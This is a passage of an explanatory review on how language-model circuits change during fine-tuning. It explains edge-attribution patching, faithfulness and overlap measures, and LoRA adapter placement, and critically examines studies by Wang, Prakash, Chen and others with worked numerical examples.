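# How Circuits Change During Fine-Tuning, and Whether Circuit-Guided LoRA Beats Uniform LoRA

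## Circuits, edge scores and low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a narrower set of examples to make it better at some task, such as adding numbers or following instructions. It changes the model's answers, but the answers alone do not show what changed inside the model. One way to investigate is mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations of neural networks. Researchers find the circuit, the small part of the network that produces a behaviour, both before and after fine-tuning, and compare the two.

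Such comparisons raise the questions of how fine-tuning changes a circuit and whether knowing this helps engineers fine-tune better. The second question concerns low-rank adapters, small trainable add-ons that let engineers tune large models with fewer resources. Engineers have to choose where in the network to place them. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) addressed both questions in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*. They reported that fine-tuning on arithmetic changes the connections in a circuit more than its components, and they then gave larger adapters to the layers where the connections had changed most. The observation and the method need separate evidence, because the method could be useless even if the observation is correct, or could work for some unrelated reason.

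### A transformer as a graph

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and move information between positions. In "226 − 68 =", for example, a head can move information about 226 to the position of the equals sign, where the model has to produce the answer. The MLP is a small network that processes the vector at each position separately.

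Circuit research relies on the description of this machinery in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each head and each MLP takes its input from a running total, the residual stream, and adds its output to that total rather than passing it directly to the next component. Because the total is a sum, the input to any component can be split into the original token vector and the separate outputs of all earlier components.

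That split is what turns the model into a graph. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, take attention heads and MLPs as the nodes, and draw an edge from node u to node v wherever the output of u forms part of the input to v. Every node therefore has an edge to every node downstream, and the edges pile up fast. GPT-2 small, the model that circuit researchers have studied most, has 12 blocks with 12 heads and one MLP each. That makes 156 nodes, or 158 with the input and the final output, but 32,491 edges. (The number is so high partly because a head uses the stream three times over, to form its query, its key and its value, and each use counts as a separate connection.)

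A circuit is a subgraph containing some of the nodes and some of the edges between them. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, write this formally as C = (V_C, E_C), with V_C ⊆ V and E_C ⊆ E. Definitions often add that a circuit should be the smallest subgraph that performs the task, but in practice researchers seldom show this. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, acknowledge that they test whether a set of components is sufficient and do not claim that a smaller set would fail.

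### Patching one sum into another

Researchers find out which parts of a model matter by intervening on them and checking how the answer changes. The basic experiment is activation patching, which *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) applies to arithmetic prompts. The clean prompt is "226 − 68 =", which the model correctly completes with 158. The corrupted prompt is "21 + 17 =", which has a different answer.

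They first run the model on "21 + 17 =" and store the output of every component. Then they run it on "226 − 68 =", but at one chosen head or MLP they overwrite the output with the stored one. Everything downstream continues from the altered value. If 158 becomes less likely, or 38 more likely, that component was carrying something the answer depends on. Their effect measure averages the two relative shifts:

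E = ½ [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

where P is the probability before the patch and P\* the probability after it. Suppose a patch halves the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and doubles that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.02. Both terms equal 1, and so does E. A patch that moves neither probability scores 0. In Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, Nikankin and colleagues found that most MLPs had a sizeable effect on arithmetic and very few attention heads did.

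Patching can also go the other way. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that runs the model on the corrupted prompt, inserts one clean activation, and checks whether the clean answer returns. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising and the reverse noising, and warn that the two are not symmetric. If a component needs input from both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but when both are corrupted, restoring only one does not repair it. If A or B alone is enough, corrupting one has no effect because the other is sufficient. Noising therefore finds necessary components and denoising finds sufficient ones, so the two methods can produce different circuits.

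The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much, because patching can only reveal components that respond differently to the two prompts. In the addition and subtraction task of Wang and colleagues, the corrupted prompt changes the operation, while in their task on least common multiples it can change the numbers. A component that handles the operands in the same way under plus and minus has the same activation in both runs, so patching it has no effect, even if the model's answer depends on it. An "addition circuit" found with such a pair is therefore mainly a circuit for distinguishing addition from subtraction. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports more generally that different ways of corrupting the prompt and measuring the effect can lead to different interpretations of the same model.

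### The EAP-IG score

Exact patching runs the model once for every edge and every pair of prompts, which is more than 32,000 runs per pair even in GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge. For an edge from node u to node v, it multiplies the difference between the corrupted and clean outputs of u by the gradient of the loss at the input to v. The loss is a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse, and the gradient is the rate at which the loss would change if that input changed slightly. EAP scores all the edges at once with two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients.

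The weakness of the estimate is that it uses the slope at a single point. A model that is very sure of its answer may sit on a flat stretch of the loss, where small nudges change nothing although a full swap of activations would change a great deal. EAP then gives an important edge a score near zero. Hanna and colleagues fix this by borrowing integrated gradients, an older technique for attributing a prediction to its inputs. They average the slope over several points on the straight line from the corrupted input to the clean one. The result is EAP-IG, the method behind much of the evidence on fine-tuning:

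score(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), summed over k = 1, …, m

Here z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and x and x′ are those prompts as token vectors, which lets us compute points between them. L is the loss, ∇_v is its gradient with respect to the input to v, and m is the number of steps.

In an invented example, an edge carries the number 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so the change from clean to corrupted is −2. The gradients at five steps from the corrupted end to the clean end are −0.5, −0.4, −0.1, 0 and 0. Their average is −0.2, and multiplying it by the change gives a score of 0.4, which means that corrupting this edge should raise the loss by about 0.4. Plain EAP uses only the gradient at the clean end, which is 0, so the edge would drop out of the circuit.

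Hanna and colleagues chose m = 5 after finding that using more than two steps gave similar results on the three tasks they checked. On GPT-2 small, EAP-IG did much better than EAP on some tasks. For subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were wholly unfaithful until they included 1,000 edges, partly because EAP undervalued the edge from the input to the first MLP. EAP-IG is still an approximation. On a task where the model must name the person receiving an object, circuits from exact patching quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while both gradient methods levelled off at 0.6 when the researchers used the task's own metric.

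The name also covers more than one procedure. Hanna and colleagues interpolate between inputs. Wang and colleagues cite them and also use five steps, but describe interpolating between clean and corrupted activations. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat these as separate estimators and find that the resulting circuits can change considerably with such choices, or even with just a new sample of prompts.

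### Cutting out a circuit and testing it

Once the edges are scored, a cutoff determines which ones form the circuit. The simplest rule keeps the top k edges, or the top few per cent, by absolute score. The score's sign is ignored because edges that push against the right answer are also part of the mechanism. Hanna and colleagues aimed for 1–2% of the edges, while Wang and colleagues, with harder tasks and a larger model, kept 5%. Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the smallest k at which the circuit reproduced 99–101% of the model's performance, and needed 100 to 900 edges, less than 0.1% of the total.

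Ranking edges by score can also keep an edge whose source node receives nothing from the rest of the circuit, so the edge isn't part of a complete path. Hanna and colleagues therefore build the circuit greedily, working backwards from the output. At each step they add the highest-scoring edge that feeds a node already in the circuit, and at the end they prune whatever remains unconnected.

The test of the finished circuit is faithfulness. The researchers run the model on the clean prompt and corrupt every edge outside the circuit. If the circuit carries the behaviour, the performance should barely move. Hanna and colleagues put the result on a common scale,

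faithfulness = (c − b′) / (b − b′)

where c is the circuit's performance, b that of the full model on clean prompts and b′ that of the full model on corrupted ones. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, b is 0.16 and b′ is −0.16. A circuit that reaches 0.12 would have a faithfulness of 0.28/0.32, or 0.875. Wang and colleagues use a different formula, 1 − |F(M) − F(C)|/F(M), with F(M) the performance of the full model and F(C) that of the circuit. Fed with the same numbers it gives 1 − 0.04/0.16, or 75%. Faithfulness figures from different studies are therefore hard to set side by side. Some studies also replace the outside activations with averages instead of corrupted values, as Nikankin and colleagues did for their arithmetic circuit, which scored 0.96.

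Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit's output matches the model's, whether or not the model is correct. A circuit can be highly faithful to a model that adds badly, so researchers can extract circuits from both the weak model before fine-tuning and the strong model after it.

### Overlap between two circuits

The usual measure of similarity between two circuits is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two top-10 lists that share 9 items contain 11 different items, so their overlap is 9/11 = 0.82. Two top-50 lists that share 38 items contain 62 different items, so their overlap is 38/62 = 0.61.

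Other studies report the shared fraction instead, 90% and 76% in these examples, and the same result then looks milder. Conversion is easy when the two sets have equal size. Let each have n items and let them share a fraction s. The intersection is sn and the union is 2n − sn, so

J = s / (2 − s), and in the other direction s = 2J / (1 + J).

Wang and colleagues use both kinds of number in one paper. To compare circuits for different arithmetic tasks, they count shared edges among the top k. The circuit for addition and subtraction shares 357 of its top 1,000 edges with the circuit for multiplication and division, a Jaccard overlap of 0.22.

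The formula fails when the sets differ in size, and the choice of measure can then change the conclusion. Bertolazzi and colleagues compared two circuits that detect different types of arithmetic error in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. One circuit had 245 edges, the other had 53, and they shared 49. Dividing the shared edges by the size of the smaller circuit gives 0.92, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the model uses essentially one circuit for both error types. The Jaccard overlap, which divides the shared edges by the 249 edges in either circuit, is 0.20.

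Node overlap and edge overlap also have different baselines. A model has far fewer nodes than edges, so even largely unrelated circuits will share a fair number of nodes. Across pairs of different tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found a node overlap of at least 0.25, while edge overlap was often between 0.05 and 0.15. If edge overlap drops after fine-tuning while node overlap stays steady, the interpretation has to account for this difference in baselines.

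Overlap also doesn't establish that two circuits do the same thing, because a few missing edges can matter more than hundreds of shared ones. In one of Hanna and colleagues' tests, an EAP circuit contained at least 90% of the nodes of a carefully hand-built circuit but had a faithfulness of zero.

### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction beside them. For a weight matrix W that turns an input x into an output h, the adapted version is

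h = Wx + (α/r)BAx, which amounts to replacing W with W + (α/r)BA.

If W has d_in inputs and d_out outputs, A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can have, and is usually much smaller than W's dimensions. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the correction is zero at first and the model starts unchanged. After training, engineers can add the product BA to W, and the model runs as fast as it did before.

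The factor α/r scales the correction. Hu and colleagues set α to the first rank they tried and did not tune it. If α stays fixed, raising the rank from 8 to 32 cuts the factor to a quarter of its value. Changing the rank therefore also changes the scaling unless α changes in proportion, which is easy to overlook in a comparison meant to vary only the rank.

A rank-r adapter adds r(d_in + d_out) trainable parameters to a matrix that has d_in × d_out parameters (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). GPT-3, the largest model Hu and colleagues used, has 96 layers and square attention matrices of width 12,288. At rank 4, one adapter has 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304 parameters, while the matrix it adapts has about 151 million. Adapting the query and value matrices in every layer takes 192 adapters, with about 18.9 million parameters in total, or roughly 0.01% of the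 model's 175 billion. This total is proportional to the rank used across the layers.

Uniform LoRA, the standard choice, uses the same rank in every adapted layer. Hu and colleagues found that the type of matrix adapted matters. On WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, GPT-3 reached 70.4% with rank-8 adapters on the query matrices alone, and 73.7% when the same number of parameters went into rank-4 adapters on queries and values. Raising the rank made much less difference. With adapters on queries and values, accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64, well within the run-to-run variation of about half a point. This weakens the case for raising the rank in selected layers, although Hu and colleagues expected harder adaptations, such as to a new language, to need a higher rank.

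A circuit does not directly show where to place adapters, because its edges have no weights of their own. Elhage and colleagues describe the link between two components as a product of one component's output weights and the other's input weights. An adapter on an attention layer's output matrix can therefore alter every edge that leaves any head in that layer, including edges unrelated to the task. To guide placement with a circuit, researchers have to add up the edge changes in each layer and enlarge the adapters in the layers with the highest totals. To test whether the circuit helped, they have to compare the result with uniform LoRA of similar size and with a random-placement control, which gives the same amount of extra rank to randomly chosen layers.

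## Circuits tracked through a fine-tuning run

Comparing circuits from before and after fine-tuning shows how much a model has changed, but not how it changed along the way. Some researchers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the model made during training, and extract a circuit from each. The series shows how fast the circuit changes, when it settles, and which layers change. Wang and colleagues collected such a series while models learned arithmetic, and it is the source of the claim that fine-tuning changes edges more than nodes.

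### Tasks that the untuned model mostly fails

Earlier comparisons by Prakash and colleagues and by Chhabra and colleagues found that fine-tuning made only small additions to the circuit. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was because of the tasks those studies used. For example, GPT-2 can already name the person who receives an object about 98% of the time, so fine-tuning has little to improve.

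They therefore wrote five kinds of arithmetic problem that their main model, Pythia-1.4B (an open model with 1.4 billion parameters), mostly gets wrong. One kind covers addition and subtraction, and another covers multiplication and division. In the other three, the model has to continue a sequence such as "26, 66, 106, 146", find a least common multiple, or evaluate a linear function. In a typical function problem, the model is given y = 5x + 201 and the values of y for x = 1, 2 and 3, and has to find the value at x = 4.

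The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent before tuning, after uniform LoRA at rank 32, and after full fine-tuning.

| Task | Problems | Untuned | LoRA, rank 32 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add/subtract, up to 100 | 5,000 | 46.9 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| Add/subtract, up to 200 | 5,000 | 24.9 | 90.3 | 90.5 |
| Add/subtract, up to 300 | 5,000 | 18.3 | 80.5 | 79.2 |
| Add/subtract, up to 400 | 5,000 | 12.2 | 78.2 | 75.3 |
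| Add/subtract, up to 500 | 5,000 | 9.9 | 69.7 | 63.6 |
| Multiply/divide | 2,000 | 39.75 | 96.25 | 95.75 |
| Sequences | 5,000 | 15.7 | 92.7 | 91.5 |
| Least common multiple | 2,500 | 18.8 | 92.8 | 91.4 |
| Linear functions | 5,000 | 32.0 | 98.6 | 100.0 |

LoRA raises accuracy by at least 50 percentage points on every task, so if learning something new requires a different circuit, the difference should show up here. Wang and colleagues trained on 80% of the problems and kept the rest for extracting circuits and measuring accuracy. They compared the circuit at the start of training with those at ten later checkpoints. The runs are short. On the easiest addition task, two passes through 4,000 training problems, with 32 problems per weight update, take about 250 updates.

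### A circuit for wrong answers

The model in which the early addition circuits were found got nine out of ten sums wrong. EAP-IG scores the edges of any network, even one with random weights, and the top-scoring 5% always form a subgraph. Wang and colleagues therefore had to show that these circuits were more than an artefact of the method.

Faithfulness was high from the beginning. It exceeded 80% at every checkpoint for most tasks. The one exception in the main set was addition and subtraction before tuning, at 77.5%. For the wider number ranges, it stayed above 70%.

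The researchers also introduced a robustness test for circuits. They altered between 10% and 90% of the data, for instance by changing 7 + 12 to 7 + 15 or 12 + 7 to 12 − 7. They then extracted a new circuit from the altered data and computed the Jaccard overlap between its edges and those of the original circuit. They ran the test on the pre-trained model, the fine-tuned model and a randomly initialised one. Both trained models kept far more of their edges than the random one on all five kinds of task.

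This rules out the worst case, in which the early circuits are arbitrary, but a random network is an easy baseline to beat. It has no mechanisms for processing numbers, whereas any trained language model can recognise digits and predict that a number follows an equals sign. Edges that do this will be stable across prompts whether or not they help to compute the sum. The starting circuit is probably best understood as the set of paths the model uses to produce a numerical answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

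### The change rate

To measure how much a circuit changes during a run, Wang and colleagues count the nodes or edges that change between each checkpoint and the next, divide each count by the size of the initial circuit, and take the average:

change rate = (1/n) Σ (Δs_t→t+1 / S₀) × 100%, summed over t = 0, …, n − 1

Here n is the number of steps between checkpoints, Δs_t→t+1 is the number of nodes (or edges) that enter or leave the circuit between checkpoints t and t + 1, and S₀ is the number in the initial circuit.

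As a hypothetical example, suppose a circuit starts with 200 nodes and 10,000 edges. Over three steps, 1,500, 900 and 600 edges enter or leave it, an average of 1,000 per step, so the edge change rate is 10%. Over the same steps, 12, 8 and 4 nodes enter or leave, an average of 8 per step, so the node change rate is 4%. The edge rate is 2.5 times the node rate.

In a study published at ICML 2025, Wang and colleagues found that the edge rate was two to three times the node rate on addition and subtraction, sequences, and least common multiples. They contrasted this result with the earlier reports of small additions.

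The change rate is easy to over-interpret. If the circuit always has the same number of edges, each edge that enters replaces another, so the 1,500 changes in the example are 750 replacements, and the first two circuits still have a Jaccard overlap of 0.86. The rate is also an average over steps and does not measure the distance from start to finish. An edge that leaves and comes back counts as two changes, even though the final circuit is the same. The rate also depends on how far apart the checkpoints are, so it is risky to compare rates from runs of different lengths.

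The number of changes fell from checkpoint to checkpoint as accuracy rose, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the circuit converges. This is plausible, but it is weak evidence of the final circuit's quality. Weights usually move less towards the end of a run, as the loss flattens, so the circuit would stabilize whether the mechanism was good or mediocre.

The added and deleted edges were mostly in the middle layers, and the added nodes were mostly in the middle and later layers. The first layers hardly changed. On the tasks other than addition and subtraction, the circuits relied more on the later layers. Wang and colleagues base these findings on diagrams of the circuits before and after tuning, which may exaggerate the concentration of changes in the middle. Every node connects to every later node, so more than half of all possible edges in a 24-layer model like Pythia-1.4B cross the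 midpoint, and a diagram of randomly chosen edges would also look crowded there. Dividing the number of changed edges in each layer by the number of edges that layer could have would show whether the middle layers changed disproportionately. These figures would also be useful for CircuitLoRA, the researchers' circuit-guided adapters.

Wang and colleagues repeated the measurements with other tuning methods. AdaLoRA redistributes rank among the adapters during training, and IA3 trains only small vectors that rescale some of the model's activations. With both methods, as with LoRA, edges changed more than nodes, and the changes gradually slowed. IA3 had the lowest change rates for both nodes and edges, which the researchers attribute to its having fewer trainable parameters. Full fine-tuning produced the same pattern, as did tests on two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. OPT-6.7B, the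 largest of the three models, had the highest change rates.

A pattern that appears with every method and model could be a general fact about fine-tuning, or it could result from how the researchers measure change.

### Why node sets look stable

Hanna and colleagues' pruning procedure removes a node only if it has no incoming edges or no outgoing edges left, so one of each can be enough to keep it in the circuit. With thousands of edges and only a few hundred nodes, nodes do not easily drop out.

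The size of this effect is easy to estimate for Pythia-1.4B. (The figures in this and the next two paragraphs are the writer's own calculations from the models' dimensions, not results reported by Wang and colleagues.) The model has 24 layers with 16 heads and one MLP each, which makes 408 nodes, or 410 with the input and output. If the query, key and value inputs of each head count separately, as they do in the edge total for GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B has roughly 230,000 edges. Keeping 5% of them leaves about 11,500. Each edge has two ends, so the average node has about 56 edges in the circuit (2 × 11,500 / 410) and could lose 50 of them and still count as unchanged.

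Now suppose that someone draws 5% of the edges by lottery, and then does it again. Every head has more than 1,100 possible edges, and the chance that the lottery misses all of them is practically zero. Both random circuits therefore touch all 410 nodes, and their node overlap is 1. But they share only about 5% of their edges, which gives a Jaccard overlap of 0.05 / 1.95, or 0.03. Two circuits that have nothing to do with each other would thus appear to have perfectly stable nodes and almost completely new edges. (Pruning would remove some nodes near the two ends of the network, where there are few possible connections, but would leave the middle full.)

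The imbalance is greater in larger models. By the same count, OPT-6.7B has 1,058 nodes and a circuit of about 80,000 edges, so the average node connects to about 150 edges.

In real circuits, unlike in the lottery, high-scoring edges tend to gather on certain heads and MLPs. This leaves other nodes attached by only one or two edges, so they can easily drop out, which would explain why the node change rates that Wang and colleagues report are well above zero. But the lottery shows that we should expect the edge rate to exceed the node rate anyway, so a higher edge rate doesn't show that fine-tuning tends to rewire old components rather than recruit new ones. In the lottery, the edge rate would be infinitely many times the node rate, so a factor of two or three is, if anything, modest.

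The gap between node and edge overlap across tasks in untuned GPT-2 small fits this, and it remains even when the tasks are closely related. Hanna and colleagues compared three versions of a task in which the model continues a range or list with a larger number, using years, prices, or plain sequences. The circuits shared at least 60% of their nodes by Jaccard overlap but only about 40% of their edges. These circuits were much sparser than those of Wang and colleagues.

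A fairer comparison of nodes and edges would be equally selective about both, for instance by ranking nodes by the total score of their edges and tracking only the top 5%, which would be about 20 nodes in Pythia-1.4B. Another would extract two circuits from the same checkpoint with different prompts and check whether the edge rate exceeds the node rate by the same factor there. Wang and colleagues report neither comparison. Their robustness scores come close to the second, but cover only edges.

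### Edges around the cut-off

The edge change rate has its own problem, because it counts edges that enter or leave the circuit regardless of how much their scores change. Edges just above and just below the cut-off have almost the same scores, so a tiny change can move an edge from 11,490th to 11,510th between checkpoints. That counts as a change, and it counts again each time the edge crosses the cut-off. An edge near the top can become ten times as important without adding to the count.

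If small random shifts in the scores pushed 300 edges of Pythia-1.4B below the cut-off at each step and lifted 300 others above it, a circuit of 11,500 edges would show 600 changes, or a change rate of about 5%, even though the mechanism stayed the same. The changed edges would also be the least important ones in the circuit. A raw change rate therefore does not distinguish reorganisation from random movement across the cut-off, and a method that ranks layers by the number of changed edges could in effect rank them by how many borderline edges they have.

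A better test is whether the new edges affect the model's behavior. Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran this test for factual knowledge in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* They invented people, each with a birth date, city, university, field of study and employer, wrote short texts about them, and trained four small models on these texts. This is continual pre-training, which differs from fine-tuning mainly in that the model learns to predict ordinary text rather than task answers. They extracted circuits with EAP-IG throughout training.

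The overlap with the final circuit rose over time for both nodes and edges, quickly at first and then more slowly. The turning point came at epoch 7 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) in GPT-2 small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 medium, and epoch 1 in TinyLlama and Phi-1.5. In GPT-2 small, Ou and colleagues then combined the weights of each checkpoint with the circuit layout of another, taken from the start of training, just before or just after the turning point, or the end. For each combination, they measured how often the first token of the right answer was among the ten most likely tokens.

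The layouts all began to improve only after the turning point, and the two later ones ended up performing 54% better on average than the two earlier ones. Flicker would not produce such a gap, so at least some of the new layout matters for the new facts. The layouts differed in both edges and nodes, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. The circuits were also large, since the researchers kept 8,000 edges in GPT-2 small, a quarter of the total.

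*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) compares the circuit at each epoch of continual pre-training with that of the base model. The overlap dropped sharply in the first epoch and kept falling, even though the new texts resembled the original training data. The circuits' performance on factual questions went up and down. These results are compatible with the convergence that Wang and colleagues saw, because a circuit can change less and less and still move further from where it started. Small changes late in a run therefore don't show that the original mechanism has survived.

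### Cases where the nodes change

Nodes can also change during pre-training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracks the node sets of circuits in the Pythia models and finds that components enter and leave the circuits throughout training, although the circuits gradually become more like the final one. The node sets were more stable in larger models than in the smallest two, which have 70 and 160 million parameters. Wang and colleagues found higher change rates in larger models, but their three models came from different families, so size may not be the reason.

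*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a change in one of the most important nodes of the circuit Pythia-1B uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. The model learns this behaviour early in pre-training. At first, information on whether the subject is singular or plural travels mainly through an attention head in layer 15. Well after the model has learned the behaviour, a head in layer 13 carries most of this information, and the neurons that used to route through the old head shift to the new one.

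Neither study contradicts Wang and colleagues, because pre-training involves far more updates than the few hundred in an arithmetic run. But both show that a circuit's nodes do not always stay the same during training. An overlap score for the whole node set could also miss one head taking over another's role, as happened in Pythia-1B, because both heads may belong to the circuit before and after the change.

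### Circuit Distance and Circuit Stability

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, use a measure of change that has no cut-off. For every edge they define an effect I, the size of the change in the model's output scores when they patch that edge. The Circuit Distance between two states of the model, θ and θ′, is the sum of the absolute differences:

CD = Σ | I(edge, θ) − I(edge, θ′) |, summed over all edges

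They then divide by the largest range of effects to make tasks with different output scales comparable. If three edges have effects of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.02 before tuning and 0.40, 0.30 and 0.06 after it, the distance before this division is 0.10 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.14. A borderline edge whose effect hardly changes now adds very little to the distance. However, absolute differences never cancel out, so small random errors on many thousands of edges still add up to a positive distance.

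Chen and colleagues' second measure, Circuit Stability, describes a single state of the model. They draw two random samples, each a fifth of the task's data, extract a circuit using each, rank all the edges by effect, and compute the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical. They interpret a high value as a sign that the mechanism has consolidated, and a low one as a sign that it is still forming.

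They trained all the weights of Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B for ten epochs and took 20 measurements per epoch. In most runs the model learned a target task alongside OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions used to represent the abilities it was supposed to keep. Their nodes are single weight matrices, such as a head's query matrix or one of the two matrices in an MLP, so their results are not directly comparable to Wang and colleagues' node counts. They call unrestricted training "free evolution" to distinguish it from later trials that froze everything outside the circuit.

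In free evolution, the attention parts of the circuits moved further than the MLP parts. On arithmetic in Mistral-7B, the distance was 1.67 for attention and 0.67 for MLPs (all distances are in units of 10⁻⁵). Chen and colleagues relate this to the common view in interpretability research that attention heads carry skills, such as continuing a repeated pattern, while MLPs store facts. Attention distances were 1.65 and 1.54 on two skill tasks, pattern completion and list reversal, and 1.15 and 1.20 on two factual tasks, FEVER and zsRE. MLP distances were about 0.8 on the skill tasks and 0.4 on the factual tasks.

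The pattern did not hold on the Gender task, where the model chooses "he" or "she" to match a name. The MLP parts moved slightly further than the attention parts there, 0.95 against 0.89.

The comparison itself also calls for caution, for two reasons. First, the definition adds up differences over edges without dividing by the number of edges, and these models have far more attention matrices than MLP matrices. If the published figures follow the definition literally, attention has more differences to add up. Second, attention was less stable. On arithmetic, its Circuit Stability was 0.45, against 0.66 for MLPs, so two samples of prompts already gave considerably different attention edges at the same point in training. Some of the extra movement measured in attention may come from this variation between samples.

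An experiment with different amounts of training data suggests that noise is not the whole story. Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to name the person who receives an object, with between 500 and 100,000 examples. The stability of the attention edges rose from 0.55 to 0.70, but their distance hardly fell, from 1.57 to 1.50. If sampling noise were the main source of the distance, the larger samples should have reduced it more. (The rise in stability need not mean that the model had learned the mechanism more firmly. A fifth of 100,000 examples is a much bigger sample than a fifth of 500, and bigger samples agree better anyway.)

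Most of the change in the circuit comes early. When the model learned only pattern completion, the distance from the starting circuit reached 1.25 after one epoch, peaked at 1.65 after three, and ended at 1.35. This resembles the sharp early drop in overlap during continual pre-training. But accuracy fell from 45% to zero during the run before recovering to 88%, and stability fell from 0.63 to 0.16 before rising to 0.89, so a smoother run might change the circuit less.

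Other tasks in the training mix also change the circuit. When the target task was pattern completion, the attention distance was 1.43 for a model trained on that task alone and 1.85 for one that also had to maintain ten other tasks.

The most informative comparison is by the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues chose three tasks on which Mistral-7B started above 70% accuracy and three on which it started below 40%. For the first three, they also made sets of 500 problems that the model already answered correctly, so it started at 100%. The distances and stabilities in the table are averages over the three tasks in each group, calculated from the single-task figures.

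| Starting accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) | Attention distance | MLP distance | Attention stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | +30 to +39 | 1.64 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Above 70% | +3 to +23 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 100% | −3 to −7 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Circuits changed most on tasks the model could not yet do. This supports Wang and colleagues' suspicion that circuits changed little in earlier studies because the tasks were too easy. However, the groups contain different tasks, so they differ in more than starting accuracy.

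The bottom row is harder to reconcile with the idea that changes in a circuit show where learning takes place. The model had no room to improve on these problems, and its accuracy on them fell, yet the attention edges changed about as much as they did on the ordinary versions of the same tasks. Part of the change in any fine-tuning run may therefore be drift, side effects of the second task, or measurement error. An engineer who gives more capacity to the layers that changed most is assuming that this part is small or spread evenly across the layers.

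## Circuits compared in models before and after tuning

Developers usually publish the original and tuned versions of a model but not the checkpoints in between, so for most well-known models researchers can compare only these two versions. They can test whether the original model's circuit still works in the tuned model, but they can't see the order in which the circuit changed. The earliest studies ran this test and concluded that tuning strengthens the existing circuit. Wang and colleagues reported high edge change rates and described something closer to rewiring. Later comparisons have produced evidence for both views.

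### The old circuit inside the tuned model

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking, the ability to keep track of which object is where. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes ("the apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and so on) and end with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". Guessing among the seven objects gives 14% accuracy.

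The researchers compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna was tuned on conversations with users, Goat was tuned on arithmetic with LoRA, and FLoat had the same arithmetic training without LoRA. None of this training involved boxes, yet Goat and FLoat were much better than Llama-7B at the box task.

The researchers found the circuit in Llama-7B using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only the signal on a chosen route between two components. The circuit consists of 72 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, plus all the MLPs. They then kept the same 72 heads in each tuned model and replaced each remaining head's output with its average. Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's accuracy.

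| Model | Tuned on | Full model | Llama-7B's circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna | conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat | arithmetic, LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

In Goat, the circuit from the original model scored 73% on its own, higher than the full original model. Fine-tuning therefore improved components that already did this job. Random sets of heads of the same size scored at most 1%.

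Goat gained 16 points over Llama-7B, but the original 72-head circuit accounts for only 7 of them, and the other 9 depend on heads outside it. When Prakash and colleagues extracted new circuits from Goat and FLoat, they found 175 heads in each, roughly a superset of the original 72. Even if all 72 are among the 175, the Jaccard overlap is only 72/175, or 0.41.

The researchers called this enhancement rather than a new mechanism because the heads added by tuning joined groups that were already in the circuit. Some heads find the position of the right object in the list, others pass this position on, and a last group fetches the object. To check whether the heads carry positions, the researchers took activations from a prompt that asks about the third box and inserted them into a prompt that lists other objects and asks about the first. If they do, the model should name the third object in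 the new list. The position heads passed this test in all four models.

The researchers also introduced cross-model activation patching, which copies the output of a component in one model into the same component of another while both process the same prompt. Copying the outputs of the object-fetching heads from Goat or FLoat into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to that of the tuned model. This shows that the improvement is present in the outputs of these heads, but training may have produced it in earlier layers, whose computations also affect those outputs.

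### Training on the task itself

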